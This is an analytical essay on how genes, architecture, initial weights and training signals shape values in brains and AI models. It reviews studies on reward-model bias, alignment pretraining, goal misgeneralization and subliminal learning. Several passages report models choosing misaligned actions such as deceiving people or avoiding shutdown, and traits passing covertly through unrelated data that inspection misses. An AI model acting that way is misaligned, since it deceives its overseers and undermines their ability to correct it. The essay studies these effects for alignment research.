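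These studies refute the idea that genes affect only the brain below the cortex. But Turner and Pope assume randomness only locally, among neighboring neurons, and see no conflict between that and inherited long-range connections. Byrnes likewise counts such connections as innate architecture. An image of 39 regions can't show whether a small circuit in one of them already responds to cheating or kinship.

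Large-scale wiring could still affect values without containing any concepts. In Byrnes's account of compassion, one predictor of arousal must receive visual information and another must receive information about bodily feelings. He guesses that the second is in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. Someone born with weaker connections to that predictor might grow up less compassionate, even if every neuron in the region started with random weights. This innate difference in the cortex would influence values and be consistent with both Miller's evidence and Turner's argument.

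Stronger evidence would be an unlearned liking or aversion that disappears when researchers silence part of the cortex. None of the imaging studies Miller cites tests for this. Byrnes wouldn't be surprised by a few minor exceptions, such as a small cluster of cells that produces useful behavior without learning it. Turner says shard theory's account of how values form could still hold without the assumption of random initial wiring. But if that assumption were false, Turner would start looking for other complicated solutions evolution might have found.

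## Which innate factors limit the shaping of values by training signals?

Turner, Pope and Byrnes all think that genes influence human values largely by setting up training signals, such as rewards from innate circuits. Engineers choose an artificial network's training signals themselves. Whether that also lets them choose its values depends on what else is in place when training begins. We can write the values a system learns as

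V = F(S, E; A, R, H, W₀),

where S stands for the training signals and E for the rest of the system's experience. A is the architecture, R the learning rule, H the hyperparameters and W₀ the initial weights. Someone who controls S and E controls V only as far as the other four factors allow.

For any value a trainer wants to instill, there are four things to test:

- Representation: does the architecture allow any weights that would produce the value?
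- Reach: does training get to such weights from its starting point?
- Reversal: if the system starts with a conflicting value, can training remove it?
- Selection: if several values fit the same signals, which one does the system learn?

| | Representation | Reach | Reversal | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Sets the limit | Affects the route | Training can't change it | Makes some values easier to learn |
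| Learning rule | No effect | Some rules miss what others find | Affects how fast the starting point fades | Different rules can settle on different values |
| Hyperparameters | No effect | A zero or badly chosen learning rate can block it | A zero learning rate blocks it | Stopping early favors values near the start |
| Initial weights | No effect | A bad start can block it | Any unwanted content is here | Decide whatever the signals leave open |

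A system can fail the reach test even if its architecture is suitable. If the network that outputs v(u₁x₁ + u₂x₂) starts with all three weights at 0, gradient descent never changes them, whatever the training signal. The update to v has a factor of u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, and the updates to u₁ and u₂ have a factor of v, so every update is 0.

### Changing the target

In the two-weight example, let the output be the strength of a system's preference for an outcome, x₁ the benefit to its user, and x₂ the harm to a bystander. The trainer wants the system to learn x₁ − x₂, so that it pursues benefit and avoids harm. Three learners all start with weights (1, 1), so harm raises the output as much as benefit does. All learning rates are 1, except the frozen learner's rate for w₂, which is 0.

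| Learner | Start | After (1, 0) with target 1 | After (0, 1) with target −1 | After (1, 0) again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preset but adjustable | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Tied | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| Frozen | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |

The preset learner starts with exactly the wrong attitude to harm and loses it after one relevant example. The tied learner fails the representation test. Each time it corrects its answer about harm, it spoils its answer about benefit, so it swings back and forth for as long as training lasts. With a learning rate of 0.1, the swings would shrink, but the weights would end up near (0, 0), and the system would give almost no weight to either harm or benefit. The frozen learner's architecture allows (1, −1), but its learning rate prevents it from reaching those weights.

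So innate content may be less of an obstacle to control than innate architecture, provided that learning can still change it. Such content is easy to remove when the training signals bear on it, but otherwise it stays unchanged. The preset learner improved only because its training included an example of harm. If the trainer had used only (1, 0), this learner would have had a perfect score and continued to assign harm a positive value. A learner that started at (0, 0) would have earned the same score but assigned harm no value.

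The effects of training are harder to predict in large networks, because most weights affect many outputs and training on one subject can change behavior on another. Experiments are needed to find out how much of the starting point remains after training.

### Does training erase the starting point?

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained image classifiers that differed only in the scale of their random initial weights. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, average accuracy on new images was 26.5 percentage points higher at the best scale than at the worst, even though all the networks got over 99.5 percent of their training images right. Training for 5,000 passes through the data left the gap almost unchanged.

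Changing the learning rule to Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, cut the gap to 4.3 points. With plain gradient descent, a higher learning rate combined with a penalty on large weights reduced the gap to 0.3 points, and a standard well-tuned recipe reduced it to zero, removing the dependence on the starting point. In much deeper networks, large initial weights instead caused a failure of reach, in which training often could not fit even the training images.

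The scale of random weights has no content, so these results don't directly concern values. They do show that reversal depends on the learning rule and hyperparameters, and that neither a perfect training score nor a long training run guarantees it.

Researchers have also trained language models several times with different random seeds. A seed affects the order of the training data as well as any random initial weights (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025), so a difference between seeds can't be attributed to the initial weights alone. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word predictions of such models. The predictions first became more alike and then sharply less alike. Larger models slowly converged again late in training, but smaller ones never did. Predictions also agreed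 more on common words and grammatical words than on rare words and words with more content.

The seed can also affect how harmful a model becomes. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports that fine-tuning increased harmfulness in every case, but by different amounts. In the most extreme case, the same small model trained on the same data could score 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Some of that difference may come from randomness in generating answers. The learning rule also affects how much results vary between seeds. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which tested political preferences with three seeds, models that learned by comparing better and worse answers varied less than models that learned by imitating examples.

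### The same training from different starting models

Replacing the whole pretrained model is a much larger change than varying the random seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, made this replacement in reward models, which are networks that score answers to provide a training signal for a language model. Developers usually make a reward model by further training an existing language model on people's choices between pairs of answers. Christian and colleagues made some from Meta's Llama and others from Google's Gemma, using the same choices and hyperparameters. They then gave each reward model the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded its score for every possible one-word answer.

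Reward models built on Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success". Those built on Gemma favored words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". During training on 77,000 comparisons, the difference shrank for about the first third, then stopped shrinking. With another dataset, it took roughly 100,000 comparisons to mitigate the difference. Reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both others after that much training.

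The pretrained Llama and Gemma models already had these leanings before any training on human choices, so the difference comes from the starting models. Llama and Gemma differ in both pretraining data and architecture, so either or both could be the cause. The training method may have helped preserve the difference, because Christian and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. One-word answers are also a limited measure of what a system values.

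In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) kept the architecture the same and changed only the pretraining data. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on ordinary web text. For some models they added documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which AI systems behave well or badly in high-stakes situations. For another they removed most discussion of AI. The test questions described a situation and offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

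Before post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, the ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45 percent of the time. The rate was 31 percent for the model trained on little text about AI, 51 percent for the one trained on extra stories of bad behavior, and 9 percent for the one trained on extra stories of good behavior. After all the models went through the same post-training, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time when prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, compared with 9 percent for the model trained on extra stories of good behavior.

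The model trained on extra stories of bad behavior was better behaved after post-training than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to a bad behavior may make it easier to correct in later training.

These effects may not extend far beyond the kind of situation in the documents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) tested the same documents on a model similar to o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One version of the model was trained on 230,000 documents about good behavior, another on the same number about bad behavior, and a third on none. All three then had identical reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering, with no safety training.

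On the multiple-choice questions, the three versions still ranked in the expected order, though with smaller differences. In more realistic conversations, the versions given either kind of document scored at least as well as the version given none. When the models worked as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly. The two studies differ in model size, later training, and the amount and timing of the added text, so it isn't clear which of these made the effect fade.

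### Signals that fit more than one value

In the two-weight example, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both fit the single data point (1, 0). *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this kind of situation, in which two goals lead to the same behavior throughout training but different behavior elsewhere, goal-environment ambiguity. An agent can then learn the wrong goal and pursue it competently, which is called goal misgeneralization.

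Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a case in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. Their models had to choose a ship and crew for a trading route. One model was first trained on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules, and another on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. Both were then trained on the same 8,192 examples, where the charter and the profit motive always favored the same choice. In later tests where the two conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90 percent of the time and the second chose profit 92 percent of the time. Because the examples were the same, the difference in what the models learned to value came from their weights before that shared training.

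This changed when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2 percent, with ones that favored the opposite motive. The first model then followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, and the second chose profit only 46 percent. The drop was larger for the charter, perhaps because choosing the cheapest crew is a simpler rule to learn. In both models, a few examples that distinguished the two motives outweighed a vast amount of earlier training text, much as one example of harm corrected the preset learner.

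In ordinary conversation, however, the charter model knew the rules as well as it had before training on the conflicting examples, and was about as likely to endorse them. Asking a system about its values is therefore a poor test of whether training has changed them.

The learning rule also affected selection. In an experiment with another model, reading about the charter raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points when the model then learned from worked examples, but by only 8 points when it learned by reinforcement without reasoning before it answered. A version that did reason first sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the most profitable option.

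### A trait that passes through unrelated data

In all these experiments, a person could read the training data and tell what value it might encourage, but Alex Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 that this isn't always possible. They gave a language model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a number and trained a second model, the student, on the rest. The student became more likely to name cats as its favorite animal. The researchers called this subliminal learning and found that it generally failed when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

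They also proved a theorem that explains why a shared start helps. Suppose both models start with weights θ₀ and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount d. On some unrelated input, the teacher's output changes by about Jd, where J lists how strongly each output depends on each weight. The student, still at θ₀, trains to match that output. Gradient descent changes its weights by η JᵀJd, where η is the learning rate. To see whether this takes the student in the teacher's direction, multiply the two changes together:

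d · (η JᵀJd) = η‖Jd‖².

The result is a squared length times a positive number, so it can't be negative. The student's first step therefore goes partly in the teacher's direction, unless the input reveals nothing about the teacher's change. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step toward some trait, the student's step also moves the student toward that trait. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for networks in which the trait and the unrelated outputs depend on the same inner layers.

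In the untied learner, the initial weights can determine whether the same training example moves a student's output on a new input toward the teacher's or away from it. For example, a teacher starts with weights (0, 0), trains on the input (1, 0) with target 1, and ends with weights (1, 0). The student trains only on the input (1, 1), with the teacher's output of 1 as its target. With a learning rate of ½, a student that also starts at (0, 0) moves to (½, ½), so its output on (1, 0) rises from 0 to ½, halfway to the teacher's. A student that starts at (0, 2) outputs 2 instead of 1 on the training input, so training lowers both weights, to (−½, 1½), and its output on (1, 0) falls from 0 to −½, further from the teacher's.

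The theorem covers only the first step and, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains, doesn't guarantee that later steps continue in the same direction once the teacher has moved far from the shared starting point. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, followed a whole training run. Their teacher learned to recognize handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same initial weights and learned only to match those three outputs on images of random noise. It recognized digits with an average accuracy of 55 percent, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

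About 78 percent of the student's updates went very slightly in the direction that improved digit recognition. When Kitkana and Arora removed that part of each update, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student still matched the three outputs just as well.

Later work disagrees about what language models need for the effect. Nief, Fu and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). The effect also depended on the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model that had learned a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50 percent of its answers with the instructions used in training, but in 13 percent without those instructions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no effect when all the weights are trained or when training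 uses plain gradient descent.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) contradict both claims in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They produced the effect in Pythia, a small model, by training all its weights with plain gradient descent. They also found some transfer between models with different initial weights. The table compares students trained on a biased teacher's numbers with controls trained on an unbiased model's numbers.

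| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different pretraining text | 37% | 2.1 |
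| OLMo, different initial weights, same pretraining text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can occur without a shared starting point, but it is much stronger when the teacher and student share the whole pretrained model. Sharing only the random initial weights helps far less, and in OLMo it seems to matter no more than sharing the pretraining text. Most of the effect therefore depends on what the student has learned before it trains on the numbers.

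Part of the signal is how often the biased teacher used each number. Tang and colleagues made new lists that preserved only these frequencies. The lists produced 40 to 92 percent of the original transfer in Pythia and 5 to 36 percent in OLMo. Because this statistic is so simple, it might also influence a different model, which could explain some of the transfer between models.

In another version, the student generated ordinary text and learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next word. The trait transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and a separate comparison of small models found no consistent advantage for students that shared the teacher's starting model. But the teacher's probabilities included some for animal names, and leaving these out in a related test sharply reduced the effect, so the training signal in this version was related to the trait.

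A training signal can look harmless and still change a model's values, by an amount that depends on the model's initial weights. Trainers who inspect only the data may miss this effect. So far, the experiments by Tang and colleagues cover only simple preferences for animals, trees and colors, mostly in small models.

### How much do training signals decide?

Byrnes thinks that training signals are decisive for what a brain, or a machine built like one, would come to want, and that they are hard to design. *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* gives the example of a system whose programmers want it to cure Alzheimer's disease. They can't easily write that goal into the code because the system hasn't learned the concept yet, which is also why Turner's engineers couldn't specify trees.

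A reader suggested to Byrnes that evolution might preset some of a learned predictor's connections, so that an animal could flinch usefully from birth and improve with practice. Byrnes doubted that the human brain works this way, but mentioned a possible case in fruit flies, where some output cells of the mushroom body receive signals that may bypass the random mixing. He said little else in his theory would change if the reader were right. The brain would still need a learning algorithm and training signals, and over 99.99 percent of the information in the adult network would still come from learning.

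Byrnes seems right that later signals can correct a preset flinch. The argument from the amount of information is weaker, because that amount doesn't measure influence. For example, one frozen weight could determine a network's attitude to harm even if the network learned a million other weights from data.

Turner and Pope put more emphasis on the history of reinforcement. In their shard theory, a reward strengthens whatever led to it in that situation, so the same rewards could produce different values if they came in a different order or in different circumstances. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested something like this with agents that learned to find objects in a maze. An agent might first be rewarded for reaching a red cross and later for reaching a black diamond. They then offered 108 such agents pairs of objects,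 many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one each agent went to first.

The choices were consistent enough that a single score for each object predicted which one was chosen more often in about 90 percent of held-out pairs. Several results fit shard theory. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value it more and learned less about the new goal's other feature. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the final preferences considerably. The agents also tended to generalize by shape more than by color, probably because of their convolutional architecture. Their preferences therefore depended on their training history, but the architecture influenced which parts of that history they learned from.

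Early goals seem much more durable in Brown and Young's experiment than in the one by Baines and colleagues, where 2 percent of the examples overturned an earlier motive. The training signals may explain the difference. Baines and colleagues' conflicting examples directly favored one motive over the other, while the maze in Brown and Young's second stage contained only the new goal, so the agent lost nothing by keeping its preference for the old one.

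Critics of shard theory doubt that human value learning is a good guide to value learning in machines. Geoffrey Miller doubts it mainly because he thinks human values contain a great deal of evolved content. If he is right, a machine given humanlike rewards and experiences would still lack that content and could learn quite different values. Turner has admitted some uncertainty on this point, since evolution might have built a circuit to detect food in the simpler world models of our distant ancestors, and we might have inherited that circuit.

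The comparison could also fail without any evolved content, because the human brain may have biases that nobody has identified. In terms of the formula, giving a machine the same S and E as a child doesn't guarantee the same V if A, R, H or W₀ differs. The experiments with AI models make this a serious concern, because Llama and Gemma developed somewhat different preferences when trained on the same human judgments, even though they are far more like each other than either is like a brain. However, engineers can look for a machine's biases directly, by training it repeatedly from different starting points and seeing which values change, instead of inferring them from human beings.

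The phrase "controlling the training signals" also means different things for animals and machines. An animal's reward circuit is innate. Parents can decide when to praise a child but not whether the child finds praise rewarding. They control E, but they influence S only through circuits that evolution built. In animals, S is therefore largely an innate factor, and the claim that training signals determine values is partly a claim about genes.

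AI developers can rewrite the reward itself, which parents cannot do. But if the reward comes from a model like those Christian and colleagues studied, part of the training signal comes from that model's own pretraining. Developers who build their reward model on Gemma instead of Llama change the signal, even if they train it on the same human judgments.
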